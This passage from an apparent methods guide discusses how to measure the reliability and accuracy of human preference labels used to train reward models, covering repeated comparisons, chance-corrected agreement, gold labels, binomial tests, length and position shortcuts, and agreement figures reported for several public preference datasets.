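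Real raters sometimes make mistakes. If each rater picks their camp's answer 90% of the time, a rater's two answers to the same comparison will match 82% of the time, and different raters will still agree about half the time.

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, found a similar split. They asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Every session included the same six comparisons twice, varying the patients' sides and the order of their features. In one comparison, the first patient would gain 10 years of life, had an elderly dependent and had waited five years, while the second would gain 20 years, had no dependents and had waited three. The 52 people in the analysis gave the kidney to the first patient 52.9% of the time, so two people would agree on about half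 of their answers. Yet on average, each person chose the patient they favored more often 86.4% of the time.

That measure can't fall below 50%, and raters who flipped a coin would average 59% to 62% over 10 to 20 showings. The reported average and spread imply that two answers from the same rater matched about 79% of the time. By the formulas above, almost none of the variation was shared, about 58% was personal and 42% was noise.

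Haste probably doesn't explain most of that noise. Answers that went against a person's usual choice took longer, 13.7 seconds on average compared with 9.1. People also changed their answers more often when their other choices implied that they gave the two patients similar priority, so these comparisons may have been near ties for them.

### Running the repeats

Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items, in a later session if possible and otherwise after at least 20 other items. In their example, 500 repeats add $250 to a $5,000 project. The researcher should choose the repeats at random, because repeating only the comparisons with surprising labels would exaggerate how often raters change their minds.

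Ghafouri and colleagues also suggest 15 to 20 repeats per rater, which is too few to judge most individuals. A rater who flips a coin would match at least 15 of 20 earlier labels about 2% of the time, but a rater whose true repeat rate is 70% would do so only 42% of the time. But 20 repeats from each of 50 raters would give 1,000, enough to estimate the group's average repeat rate fairly precisely.

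The chance level depends on the order of the outputs at the second showing:

| Second showing | Chance level with no side habit | Chance level if the rater picks left 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Same order | 50% | 68% |
| Order swapped | 50% | 32% |
| Half in each order | 50% | 50% |
| Reworded, half in each order | 50% | 50% |

Repeating half the pairs in their original order and half in reverse keeps the chance level of agreement at 50%. It also reveals whether a rater tends to favor one side, because a rater who does will pick the same response again more often when the order stays the same.

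Swapping the order of the answers every time makes it impossible to separate position bias from random variation. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured how often judges changed which answer they preferred when the order was swapped. For human judges, the rate reached 33.2% on complex tasks. The measure allows ties and counts a move between a tie and a preference as a change, so judges who chose uniformly at random among the three options would have a rate of 67%. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that the measure combines position bias with random variation.

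For a rewording check, the researcher changes the wording of the question or prompt but not its meaning. Ghafouri and colleagues give "Is this response helpful?" and "Does this response assist the user effectively?" as a valid pair. Changing "accurate" to "accurate and complete" would add a second criterion, so a different answer would be reasonable. The researcher should compare the results with ordinary repeats as well as with chance. If raters give the same label 80% of the time on ordinary repeats and 65% of the time on reworded ones, the rewording accounts for about 15 percentage points of the disagreement.

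The level of agreement expected by chance depends on the rating scale. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated the similarity of two responses on a five-point scale, then rated some pairs again after a long delay with the order reversed. Every second rating was within one point of the first. This is good evidence of stability, but less striking than it sounds, since two ratings picked uniformly at random from the five points would be that close 52% of the time.

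### Memory and changes of mind

A rater who remembers an earlier answer may repeat it without judging the outputs again. If a rater who guesses at random remembers and repeats 30% of their answers and guesses again on the rest, 65% of their second answers will match the first (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5). Under the formulas above, nearly a third of the variation in that rater's labels would count as stable.

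Guessers with perfect memories would repeat every label and agree with one another half the time, just as raters split into two equal camps would. To distinguish them, researchers can check whether raters who agree on one comparison also agree on others about similar questions. Members of the same camp will, while guessers will do so only by chance. Researchers can test for this pattern by shuffling the raters' names within each comparison, as described in the previous section.

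Raters remember less of their earlier answers after a longer delay. *Ambiguous Images With Human Judgments for Robust Visual Event Classification* (2022) had annotators rate images again after five months. Their new scores correlated at 0.79 with their old ones, compared with 0.67 between different annotators. They are unlikely to have remembered many individual scores for that long, so some of the disagreement between annotators probably came from stable differences between them.

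*Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (Amidei, 2020) proposes checking whether each rater's choices among three items are consistent, much as counting circular triads does, instead of holding a second session. If ties are allowed, 13 of the 27 possible sets of answers are consistent, so a rater answering at random would be consistent 48% of the time. With forced choices the figure is 75%, which Amidei considers too high for the method to be suitable.

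A long delay gives people time to change their minds for good reasons. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated the kidney study with 404 people who completed at least three sessions. On average, 6% to 20% of a person's answers to a repeated comparison differed from their more common answer, and the share was higher when the patients' advantages were evenly balanced. Someone flipping a coin would differ 34% to 38% of the time on average over six to ten showings, so people were far from guessing.

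Some of the change followed a pattern. Many people came to rely on fewer features of the patients, perhaps because they were tired or because they had a clearer view of what mattered to them. Others kept changing the weight they gave to each feature. Keswani and colleagues trained models to predict each person's choices, and in one type of model the error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable in both their answers and their apparent reasoning than for those stable in both. They argue that choices alone can't show whether a change was legitimate. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), several participants changed their view of whether a feature mattered while explaining their reasons aloud, so a second label from them might differ because they had thought harder.

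The closest test to ordinary preference labelling is in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026). Participants compared two AI answers to their own past ChatGPT queries, one of which drew on personal information about them. Ten returned after three days to judge the same answers, without seeing their earlier choices:

| Original preference | Same answer preferred again |
|---|---|
| Much better | 34 of 46 (74%) |
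| Slightly better | 17 of 29 (59%) |
| All | 51 of 75 (68%) |

The participants could call a tie the second time. Ties made up 18% of the study's filtered judgments, and at that rate a random second answer would match the original preference 41% of the time. The participants were clearly not always guessing, but they reversed or abandoned about a third of their preferences, even though they had asked the questions themselves.

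The study then trained and tested its reward model only on the stronger preferences, because raters had been more consistent on them. With so few repeats, this difference in consistency could easily be due to chance. Dropping slight preferences also removes many near ties, so the model's 72.8% accuracy is weak evidence of how it performs on hard comparisons.

### When the same person gives very different scores

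Ghafouri and colleagues divide their spectrum, from no attitude to real preference, into four types of response. They used these to sort 44 cases in which the same person gave very different scores to an identical reply:

| Response type | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude: the person has no real preference | 25 | A routine greeting scored 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference: the person forms it on the spot from whatever stands out | 14 | A neutral reply about a celebrity as a role model scored 87 and 54 |
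| Measurement artefact: the person misreads the content or the task | 4 | A reply that only repeated the prompt scored 47 and 1 |
| Genuine preference, in this case not yet settled | 1 | A reply agreeing with a political statement scored 63 and 85 |

To estimate how common inconsistency is, Ghafouri and colleagues looked for pairs of similar prompts that the same person had scored at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. They found this gap in 136 of 683 pairs (19.9%) in PRISM, a dataset of people's scores for chatbot replies, and in 240 of 673 pairs (35.7%) in PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful prompts are.

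These figures include more than failures to repeat a judgment. In PRISM, only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had identical replies. In the others, the person scored different replies to nearly the same prompt, and one reply may have been better. An appendix gives a PRISM rate of 54.9% with the same thresholds, evidently from a wider pool of pairs. In PluriHarms, 392 of the 673 observations involve prompts that Ghafouri and colleagues think should get different scores, such as a milder and a more graphic request about animal abuse.

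The 281 observations on prompts judged equivalent are more informative. Raters scored these prompts more than 15 points apart 29% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. Some of these gaps may still reflect differences in meaning. For example, two requests about overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems had average harm scores of 80 and 65. Random inconsistency would not shift the average that much, so raters probably saw a difference between the requests or shared a reaction to the wording.

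The 44 cases show that people sometimes give very different scores to the same reply. The cases can't show how often this happens, because Ghafouri and colleagues selected them for having scores that differed by at least 15 points. Sorting the cases also required judgment. The coders called a response a non-attitude partly because the content gave no plausible basis for a preference, so it is unsurprising that they put all 18 cases involving greetings and similar exchanges in that category.

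A rater's scores can also change when their comparisons would stay the same. They might give a greeting 50 one day and 100 the next because they are using the scale differently, yet prefer it to a rude reply both times.

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's harm judgment for 18.6% of PluriHarms prompts. They simulated panels of five raters and called a prompt harmful if most scores were above 50. The less consistent half of the raters gave scores 13 points lower on average, so removing them made more prompts count as harmful.

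However, "inconsistent" has a different meaning in this analysis. The measure is the variance of a person's scores for different prompts on one theme, such as self-harm, divided by the variance of their scores for random sets of prompts. A careful rater who gives low scores to mild prompts and high scores to severe ones could therefore count as inconsistent. In the paper's appendix, 17 prompts flipped when the panels came only from the more consistent half of raters, and 11 flipped when they came only from the less consistent half. If the dataset has 150 prompts, the 18.6% is close to these two counts combined, and removing the less consistent raters alone would flip about 11%. Removing a random half of the raters would also flip some close votes, so the result needs to be compared with that rate.

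Ghafouri and colleagues consider the objection that better statistical models of noise could solve the problem. They reply that the response types need different remedies, since researchers should discard or downweight non-attitudes but fix the instructions when raters misunderstand the task. They also reject the idea that errors will average out, because the less consistent raters gave systematically lower harm scores. The way they measured inconsistency weakens this argument, but averaging would still not remove any bias that raters share.

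They argue that the raters weren't merely inattentive, because inconsistency persisted among people who passed attention checks and varied with wording and content. But passing a check doesn't guarantee attention throughout, and they attribute some of their own 44 cases to careless reading. Their answer to the objection about cost is more persuasive, since even a small set of repeats can be informative. They accept that nobody yet knows how common these problems are in preference data generally, or whether filtering out inconsistent responses would improve reward models.

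### Failing to notice a swapped choice

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested whether raters notice when someone replaces their choice. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of AI responses. After four of these comparisons, the next page showed the response the person had rejected, described it as their choice and asked them to justify it. The page omitted the other response and the original A and B labels.

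Participants failed to point out 91% of the 200 swaps. The justifications fell into four groups:

| Justification | Share of swapped choices |
|---|---|
| Pointed out the swap | 9% |
| Described the response they had originally chosen | 34.5% |
| Described the response they had rejected | 21% |
| Too vague to match to either | 35.5% |

This result can be overread, because the experiment tested whether people kept track of a choice after making it, not how they made it. Someone may trust a page that misreports their choice even after choosing for a good reason, and may remember a choice they made by tossing a coin. In over a third of cases, participants gave reasons that fitted their original choice, which suggests that they had read the response they chose and remembered something about it.

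The raters also agreed with the dataset's existing labels 56.1% of the time, which is some direct evidence that they weren't all guessing. If that figure covers all 1,000 choices, it is almost four standard errors above 50%. A habit of picking one side can't explain it, because the software randomised the positions.

The experiment shows that a written justification is weak evidence that a rater considered the choice carefully. In a fifth of the swaps, participants praised features of a response they had just rejected, and Wu found that justifications for undetected swaps were similar in length and timing to ordinary ones. Projects that ask raters for reasons shouldn't treat a fluent explanation as a substitute for repeating the comparison.

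Wu also cites earlier experiments in which people who accepted a false choice later came to prefer it. Researchers should therefore never show raters their earlier labels before a repeat, since an error in the display could change the preference they are trying to measure. Wu lists repeat testing as future work. Asking the same 50 people again about the unswapped comparisons would measure how stable their choices were, and asking about the swapped ones would show whether the false feedback had changed their preferences.

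## Comparing labels with known answers

Raters can give the same labels when asked again, agree with one another and still be wrong. Measuring their accuracy directly requires gold labels, and the result depends heavily on the source of those labels. Ideally, gold labels should not depend on the judgment of the raters or of anyone who thinks like them.

### Sources of gold labels

These sources run roughly from the most independent to the least:

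| Source | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Measured outcome | Researchers run two methods and record which scores higher | The measurement may be noisy or capture only part of quality |
| Verifiable answer | One program passes a set of hidden tests and the other fails | Few questions have answers that a machine or a proof can check |
| Planted flaw or quality gap | An editor changes the dose in one of two identical medical answers, or makes a summary contradict one page of a long report | Raters may notice the editing, or the change may not make the output worse |
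| Later event | A patient's eventual diagnosis, or a court's ruling | Other causes affect the event, which may itself be someone's judgment |
| Expert adjudication | Senior specialists decide which output is better | It is more opinion |

None of these can supply a right answer when a comparison is contested in values.

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) scored experts only on measured outcomes, not on anyone's opinion of their experiments. They recruited 24 researchers to work on eight AI research problems, with at least two on each. The researchers described experiments, a coding agent ran them on a single GPU, and the researchers used the results to choose what to try next. Each researcher's score was the performance of their final submission on test data they never saw.

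*TasteVal* doesn't measure how accurate preference labels are, because the experts chose their own experiments and learned from the results. It also compares AI models with the best human attempt at each problem, which sets a demanding standard for the models but overstates what a typical expert can do. A similar study could measure label accuracy by asking experts, before two experiments are run, which will score higher.

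Measured outcomes can be wrong too. If a share e of the gold labels are wrong, and these errors are unrelated to the raters' mistakes, then

measured accuracy − 50% = (1 − 2e) × (true accuracy − 50%).

If 10% of the gold labels are wrong, raters who are right 70% of the time will appear to be right 66% of the time. Such errors lower the measured accuracy of skilled raters but don't raise that of raters who guess. Wen and colleagues used a language model to extract their gold labels from published papers, then paid 16 students to correct them. The share of wrong labels the students found fell from 11% in the first round of cross-checking to 2.5% in the last, which is low enough to have little effect on measured accuracy.

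A later event, such as a court ruling, can be independent of the raters and still be a poor measure of quality. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) considered asking lawyers which of two briefs came from the winning side. They rejected the idea because a strong brief can lose on bad facts and a weak one can win when the law clearly favours its side. Lawyers who predicted the rulings well might be recognising the stronger case rather than the better brief.

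Expert panels can provide a very stable standard. Nagl (2026), in *SoK*, reviews research on grading legal answers, including a 1968 study in which 17 US law professors graded the same essays. One professor's grades had a reliability of 0.58, where 1 is perfect, and the average of all 17 professors' grades had a reliability of 0.96. But averaging doesn't remove preferences that the graders share, and Nagl cites evidence that grades rise with length, legible handwriting and legal jargon.

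Some datasets combine human and automatic judgments. *LegalRewardBench* (2026) scores pairs of legal answers automatically, has a person check each pair, and keeps only the pairs where the person agrees with the automatic score. This should remove many wrong labels, but it makes the remaining pairs a poor test of human raters, because the pairs where a person disagreed are gone.

Keeping only the pairs on which the automatic score and the human checker agree also removes a larger share of hard pairs than easy ones. Suppose each is right on 95% of easy pairs and 60% of hard ones, with independent errors. They will agree on about 91% of the easy pairs but only 52% of the hard ones, and 31% of the labels on the remaining hard pairs will still be wrong.

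### The exact binomial test

Suppose that raters label n comparisons, with one label on each, and k of the labels match the gold labels. If the labels are unrelated to the gold labels and each has an even chance of matching, the probability of k or more matches is

P = [C(n, k) + C(n, k + 1) + … + C(n, n)] / 2ⁿ,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k comparisons out of n. For 8 right answers out of 10, this is (45 + 10 + 1) / 1,024, or 5.5%. Doubling it gives a two-sided p-value of 11%, which allows for results equally far below chance. The two-sided test is the better choice on hard comparisons, because a shortcut can push accuracy below 50%.

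The test assumes that the labels are independent. If several people label each comparison, the researcher can either test the majority vote, so that each comparison counts once, or adjust the sample size with the design effect described earlier.

The chance level depends on the scoring rule. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) showed each pair of ideas to their models twice, with the order swapped, and gave credit only if both answers were right. Under this rule, a model that guesses independently each time scores 25% on average, and one that always picks the first idea scores zero. One of their untrained models scored 2.7% on pairs from Wen and colleagues' test. It was probably choosing by position, since a model is unlikely to prefer the worse idea so consistently.

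Wen and colleagues used the same rule for AI models and concluded that ready-made ones did no better than random guessing. GPT-4.1, for example, scored 51.9%, but this is the share of all pairs on which the model was both consistent and right. If it gave consistent answers on 80% of the pairs, it was right on 65% of those, which is well above chance. The score can't be compared with 50% unless the model was consistent on nearly every pair. It is simpler to discard the inconsistent answers, apply the binomial test to the rest, and report how many were discarded.

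### Why attention checks are not enough

Rating projects often include a few comparisons with obvious answers, such as a relevant reply against gibberish. These attention checks are good at catching people who don't read the outputs, since someone who guesses at random will pass all of a set of ten about once in 1,000 attempts.

Checks that use obvious comparisons don't measure whether a rater can judge hard ones. Suppose two careful raters each get 98% of the obvious comparisons right, but one is right on 75% of the hard comparisons and the other on only 50%. If the task includes ten checks, each rater has an 82% chance of passing them all.

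A single judge's accuracy can change considerably with difficulty. Mule and colleagues took pairs of research ideas from public leaderboards and sorted them by the gap between the two ideas' results, measured in standard deviations of the leaderboard's scores. Their best model on this test was right on 86% of pairs with a gap of about two standard deviations but only 71% of pairs with a gap of about one. GPT-5, at its highest reasoning setting, did not improve as the gap grew. It scored 62% on the smallest gaps, 61% on the middle ones and 56% on the largest, although the last group had only 91 pairs.

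Hard comparisons with gold labels make better checks. Nagl describes exam boards that hide scripts with known scores among the others to detect graders who become stricter or more lenient. A rating project could similarly hide gold-labelled comparisons at each level of difficulty. A few per rater would not be enough to judge individuals, but pooling the results would give an estimate of the group's accuracy.

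### Attorneys and planted differences in quality

Experts can clearly beat chance on complex professional work. Yang, Chen and colleagues asked practising attorneys to compare AI-written documents for 30 legal tasks, such as revising an indemnification clause or drafting counterarguments to a brief. For each task, the researchers prompted Claude Opus 4.6 to write documents at three levels of quality, so they knew the intended order before the attorneys saw them. A lawyer with over 30 years' experience reviewed several methods of varying the quality and considered the differences produced by prompting realistic for a junior lawyer's work.

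The attorneys preferred the document that was meant to be better in 66.9% of 1,530 judgments. With one document per level, there are only 90 different comparisons, each judged 17 times on average. Even if all the judgments on each comparison were identical, leaving 90 independent results, 66.9% would be about three standard errors above chance.

Combining the judgments made them much more accurate. The combined rankings for each task had an average correlation of 0.908 with the intended order, where 1 is a perfect match. Accuracy would improve similarly if errors were independent, since the majority of 17 people who are each right 66.9% of the time would then be right about 93% of the time. When attorneys instead scored each document against a list of criteria, their scores matched the intended order for only 54.2% of pairs, and the work took more than twice as long.

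The attorneys may have relied partly on presentation, since a prompt that asks for weaker work can change a document's length, formatting and tone as well as its legal substance. The gold label can also be wrong, because it records which document the researchers meant to be better, and a model won't always produce worse work when asked to. Planting an error in an otherwise identical document would be a narrower test, but it would leave less doubt about what the attorneys had detected.

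### Researchers predicting experimental results

Wen and colleagues' experts did much worse, although they were judging work in their own field. The gold label for each pair was the idea that won on more benchmarks, out of at least three. Results for both ideas came from the same paper, which reduced differences in how researchers had run the experiments. The experts read descriptions that omitted the results. The study discarded three of the 225 labels because the expert had already read about both ideas.

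The experts' majority vote was right on only 22 of 45 pairs, although individual experts matched their own panel's majority 75.1% of the time. Coin flippers would do so 68.75% of the time on average. The share of a coin-flipping panel in the majority has a standard deviation of about 12.2 percentage points, so the average over 45 panels has a standard error of 1.8 points. The experts' agreement was therefore about 3.5 standard errors above chance.

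The experts' labels agreed with one another because the experts were all responding to something they saw in the descriptions. But that feature did not indicate which idea worked better, so the labels were not accurate.

Wen and colleagues note that 75.1% is close to the 75.8% agreement between reviewers on decisions at NeurIPS 2021, a major AI conference. But the two figures have different chance levels, so similar agreement rates don't necessarily mean similar agreement beyond chance. Two committees that each accepted a quarter of papers at random would agree on 62.5% of them.

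The study also reports a "ceiling" of 60.0% for the best expert on each topic. Each of the five topics had five experts and 6 to 12 pairs, and the researchers chose the best expert using the same pairs they used to calculate the score. The best of five coin flippers on nine pairs would average 69%, so the 60% is no evidence that any expert could predict the results. A fair estimate would choose the best expert on some pairs and score that person on others, but nine pairs per topic are too few to do this well.

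Forty-five pairs are too few to show whether the experts were guessing, or to show convincingly that the fine-tuned AI system, which got 29 right, was better than the experts. Both judged the same pairs, so the test depends on the pairs that only one of them got right. The system's lead of seven would be significant at the 5% level only if there were nine or fewer such pairs. If the system's mistakes were unrelated to the experts', there would be about 23 such pairs, and the p-value would be about 0.21.

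The 45 pairs may also have been harder than usual. Wen and colleagues call them a challenging subset, and their system was 64.4% accurate on them but 77% accurate on the full test of 1,585 pairs. Experts might therefore have done better on the full test.

The results on the larger test show that the outcomes were at least partly predictable from the descriptions. In a follow-up from May 2026, Mule and colleagues trained a much smaller model on other pairs and tested it on 1,750 pairs supplied by Wen and colleagues. The model was right on 67.5% of them, with a standard error of about one percentage point. This is lower than the original system's 77% but far above chance. The follow-up had no human raters and doesn't report results for the 45 pairs separately, so it doesn't reduce the uncertainty about the experts.

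Better evidence would take much more work to collect. Wen and colleagues also tested their system on unpublished ideas, and researchers spent an average of 103 hours implementing each one. The system was right on 21 of 33 pairs (63.6%), but the two-sided p-value is 0.16. Published results take far less work to collect, but raters may have seen them before, and papers may be more likely to report comparisons that favour the method they propose.

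### Robot-control labels that contradict the reward

Accuracy below 50% can be informative. If a rater is right 30% of the time, the reversed labels would be right 70% of the time. But a reward model trained on the original labels would learn to score the worse output higher.

Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, report a possible example from June 2026. In a simulation, a robotic hand turns a pen towards a target position. Raters watched pairs of short clips and picked the better one, and the researchers compared their labels with the reward that the simulator gives for the task. The clips in one dataset came from human demonstrations and those in the other from a program trained to imitate such demonstrations:

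| Clips | Pairs | Labels that contradict the reward | 95% interval for accuracy | Two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human demonstrations | 100 | 60% | 31% to 50% | 0.06 |
| Imitating program | 100 | 55% | 36% to 55% | 0.37 |

The p-value for the two datasets together is about 0.04, which is weak evidence that the labels were worse than chance. Even this evidence depends on how Yang, Hsu and colleagues counted ties, which they don't explain. Raters could record a tie when they had no preference. If a tie counts as a contradiction, a rater who marks 20% of pairs as ties and guesses on the others will contradict the reward 60% of the time.

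They call the contradictions noise, which assumes that the raters were trying to judge the reward. The labels come from the *Preference Transformer* (2023) project, whose authors did the rating themselves. *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (2025), which uses the same labels, describes the raters as domain experts who followed specific criteria. *Preference Transformer* includes instructions for the maze, walking, hopping and gripping tasks, but not for the pen task.

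Some of those instructions deliberately asked raters to consider things the reward did not measure. For example, raters were to mark down a hopping robot that landed unsteadily even if it had travelled further. In one maze example, the reward favoured the robot closer to the goal, but the human preferred the other because the first had flipped over. *Preference Transformer* found frequent disagreement between the labels and the reward on several tasks and attributed it to what the reward left out. If raters used similar criteria for the pen task, their labels could contradict the reward and still be good answers to the question they were asked.

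The training results also make it unlikely that most of the pen labels were wrong. In *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (2023), controllers trained on these labels scored 76.3 and 75.1 on the simulator's reward, where 0 is random behaviour and 100 is expert performance. Two standard methods with direct access to the reward scored no more than 53.8 and 51.3. Yang, Hsu and colleagues' method scored 70.2 and 89.0 with the same labels. Yet when they added artificial errors to the labels for a simulated four-legged robot, every method they tested got worse as the error rate approached 50%.

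This doesn't prove that the labels were good, because the recorded clips may already show fairly competent behaviour, and a method that stays close to them could do well whatever the labels are. Training again with random labels, and then with every label reversed, would help distinguish these explanations. If all three versions scored about the same, the labels contributed little. If the reversed labels did better, the original labels probably did favour the worse behaviour.

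Before reversing labels in a real dataset, researchers should confirm the below-chance accuracy on a second set of gold labels, because some groups of raters will fall below 50% by luck. They also need to know why accuracy was below chance. If raters were following a shortcut, reversing all their labels would correct the comparisons where the shortcut fails but introduce errors where it works.

### Checking for shortcuts

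To test for a shortcut, the researcher first records which output in each pair has the suspected feature, such as being longer, being on the left or having more equations. The researcher then measures how well that feature alone predicts the preference labels, and how well it predicts the gold labels.

Suppose that the longer answer is better on 700 of 1,000 comparisons. Raters are right on 80% of those, but on only 40% of the 300 comparisons where the shorter answer is better:

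| Judge | Accuracy when the longer is better | Accuracy when the shorter is better | Accuracy on all 1,000 | Accuracy with equal numbers of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raters | 80% | 40% | 68% | 60% |
| Always picks the longer | 100% | 0% | 70% | 50% |
| Flips a coin | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

On the full set, the raters do slightly worse than a rule that uses only length. The last column averages the two groups' accuracies, which removes that rule's advantage and shows that the raters have some skill besides their preference for length. A researcher would overstate that skill by looking only at the 68% and miss it by looking only at the comparisons with shorter winners.

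Wen and colleagues' evidence that complexity misled their experts comes only from pairs in which the more mathematically complex idea had lost. The experts often chose that idea, but people who guess would also choose it about half the time. A clearer test would include pairs in which the complex idea had won. If the experts were much more accurate on those, complexity was probably influencing them. If they did equally badly on both kinds of pair, something else was responsible.

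Wen and colleagues asked a language model to suggest differences between the ideas their AI system preferred and those it rejected, and kept 289 suggestions that divided the test set reasonably evenly. On average, the system was right on 81.3% of pairs when the suggested feature favoured the winning idea and 68.5% when it did not. These average 74.9%, close to the system's overall accuracy of 77%, so none of these features alone is likely to explain most of its success. A researcher could apply the same procedure to human labels if each group had enough gold-labelled comparisons.

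The raters should then judge comparisons matched for the feature, such as pairs of answers whose lengths differ by less than 10%. If accuracy falls to 50%, the raters may have been relying mostly on length. But answers of similar length may be closer in quality, which would also lower accuracy. It is therefore best to compare accuracy on the matched pairs with accuracy on unmatched pairs that have a similar gap in measured quality.

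Changing the feature without changing the substance gives more direct evidence. Wen and colleagues added the names of famous laboratories to the descriptions of losing ideas, and their system remained accurate. Mule and colleagues reworded the winning ideas and found little change in their trained models' accuracy.

In a test of human raters, a researcher could add empty sentences to the worse answer and randomly assign half the raters to see the longer version. If the share who chose the worse answer rose from 40% without the padding to 55% with it, the padding would be the likely cause. Detecting a change of that size with 80% power takes about 170 independent labels for each version. Each rater should see only one version of a given comparison, since someone who saw both would probably notice the padding.

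Written explanations can suggest which features to test. Some of Mule and colleagues' models learned to give reasons for their choices, and one often gave superficial reasons, such as an idea being "more recent", even when the descriptions contained no dates. Human raters may be equally unaware of what influenced them, so their reasons are more useful for choosing features to test than for ruling features out.

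A feature that predicts labels may be a sign of quality rather than a shortcut. Newer methods often work better than older ones, as Mule and colleagues point out, and a longer answer may contain information that the user needs. In the example above, raters chose the longer answer 74% of the time, only slightly more often than it was better. But they also chose it on 60% of the comparisons where it was worse, and a reward model trained on their labels could learn the preference for length more easily than the weaker signal about quality.

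## What existing preference datasets show

Few public preference datasets include gold labels or repeated comparisons, so agreement between raters is often the only evidence about label quality. Published agreement figures are hard to compare because studies offered raters different options and used different statistics.

### Agreement figures on one scale

In HH-RLHF, which Anthropic released in 2022, crowdworkers compared chatbot replies, and Anthropic's researchers agreed with them 63% of the time. Wu, who cites that figure, found that his 50 participants matched the dataset's labels on only 56.1% of comparisons. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had 33 graduate students relabel 720 of the dataset's comparisons. Two students judged each comparison and could answer "None".

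MultiPref and HelpSteer2 also contain chatbot replies. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) analysed the individual labels, which the developers had previously released only in combined form. MultiPref's raters compared two replies directly. HelpSteer2's raters scored each reply from 1 to 5, and the difference between the scores served as the preference.

Two other datasets use professionals as judges. In *DesignPref* (Peng, Bigham and Wu, 2025), 20 designers judged the same 600 pairs of AI-generated mobile app screens. In *GDPval*, an OpenAI benchmark (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), experts in 44 occupations compared AI models' work with a human professional's. Each comparison took over an hour on average.

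*The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Gooding and Mansoor, 2023) gives figures for a 2020 dataset of summaries from OpenAI. *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (Yan, Lou and colleagues, 2024) reports that human annotators' scores were consistent with domain experts' scores about 70% of the time.

The table converts these figures to chance-corrected agreement where possible:

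| Dataset | Who rated what | Labels per comparison | Reported agreement | Chance level | Excess over chance | Chance-corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, 2022 | Researchers and crowdworkers, chatbot replies | 2 | 63% | 50% | 13 points | 0.26 |
| HH-RLHF, 2025 | Students, chatbot replies, "None" allowed | 2 | 59% | 36% | 23 points | 0.36 |
| HH-RLHF, 2026 | New participants against the stored labels | 1 stored, 1 or more new | 56.1% | 50% | 6 points | 0.12 |
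| Summaries, 2020 | Annotators, summaries of online posts | Varies | 72% | 50% | 22 points | 0.44 |
| MultiPref | Annotators, chatbot replies, ties allowed | 4 | Weighted kappa 0.268 | 0 | Not convertible | 0.27 (weighted) |
| HelpSteer2 | Annotators, separate scores for two replies | 3 to 5 | Weighted kappa 0.389 | 0 | Not convertible | 0.39 (weighted) |
| DesignPref | Designers, app screens | 20 | 62.4% | 50% | 12 points | 0.25 |
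| GDPval | Professionals, human and AI work | 3 | 70.8%, with half credit for ties | At least 50% | At most 21 points | At most 0.42 |
| Annotators against experts, 2024 | Annotators and domain experts, model outputs | Unknown | About 70% | Unknown | Not convertible | Not convertible |

The third option, "None", lowers the agreement expected by chance, so the students' 59% is not directly comparable to the 63% from 2022. The students chose the first reply 43% of the time, the second 37% and "None" 20%, so random labels in those proportions would match 36% of the time. Dsouza and Kovatchev's figures imply that both students picked a side on about 69% of comparisons and agreed on about 72% of those. If students had tossed a coin instead of answering "None", they would have agreed on roughly 65% of all comparisons, close to the 2022 figure.

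Sampling error alone wouldn't explain why Wu's 56.1% is lower than the 2022 figure. If the 56.1% covers all 1,000 choices, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 53% to 59%. The raters and the sample of comparisons both differed from those of 2022, and the two percentages aren't enough to tell which difference mattered.

The weighted kappas for MultiPref and HelpSteer2 are on a slightly different scale from the other figures because they weight each disagreement by the square of its size. Two raters who strongly prefer opposite responses therefore count as much further apart than two whose opposing preferences are slight. The choice of statistic can greatly change the measured agreement. In DesignPref, alpha was 0.248 when the labels recorded only which screen each designer preferred, but 0.104 when they also recorded how strongly and any mismatch counted as a full disagreement.

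Scoring replies separately probably doesn't explain HelpSteer2's higher kappa. When Dsouza and Kovatchev's students labelled the same replies in both formats, kappa on which reply was better was 0.38 from separate scores and 0.40 from direct comparisons. The difference in kappa between the datasets may come from something else, such as the choice of replies or raters.

Zhang and colleagues' figure for HelpSteer2 covers all comparisons, whereas the original public release left out comparisons with high disagreement. Such filtering makes labels look much more reliable. When Dsouza and Kovatchev dropped the comparisons with the largest disagreements, kappa for the students' direct comparisons rose from 0.40 to 0.64.

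### Ties and win rates in GDPval

GDPval gives full credit when two graders agree, half when one records a tie and the other picks a side, and none when they pick opposite sides. If the two pieces of work have random names and graders mark a share t of comparisons as ties, random labels will score

(1 + t²) / 2.

That is 50% with no ties and 52% with 20% ties, so ties add little to the chance level. A general preference for human work can add much more. If graders prefer the model's work with probability w, prefer the human's with probability l and record a tie with probability t, two graders who ignore the particular work in front of them will score

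1 − 2wl − t(1 − t).

Graders preferred GPT-4o's work to the human's 12.5% of the time. Two graders who picked GPT-4o at random at that rate would agree on 78% of comparisons if there were no ties. With 10% ties, their agreement score would be 72%. For GPT-5, which won 39% of the time, the figures are 52% and 51%.

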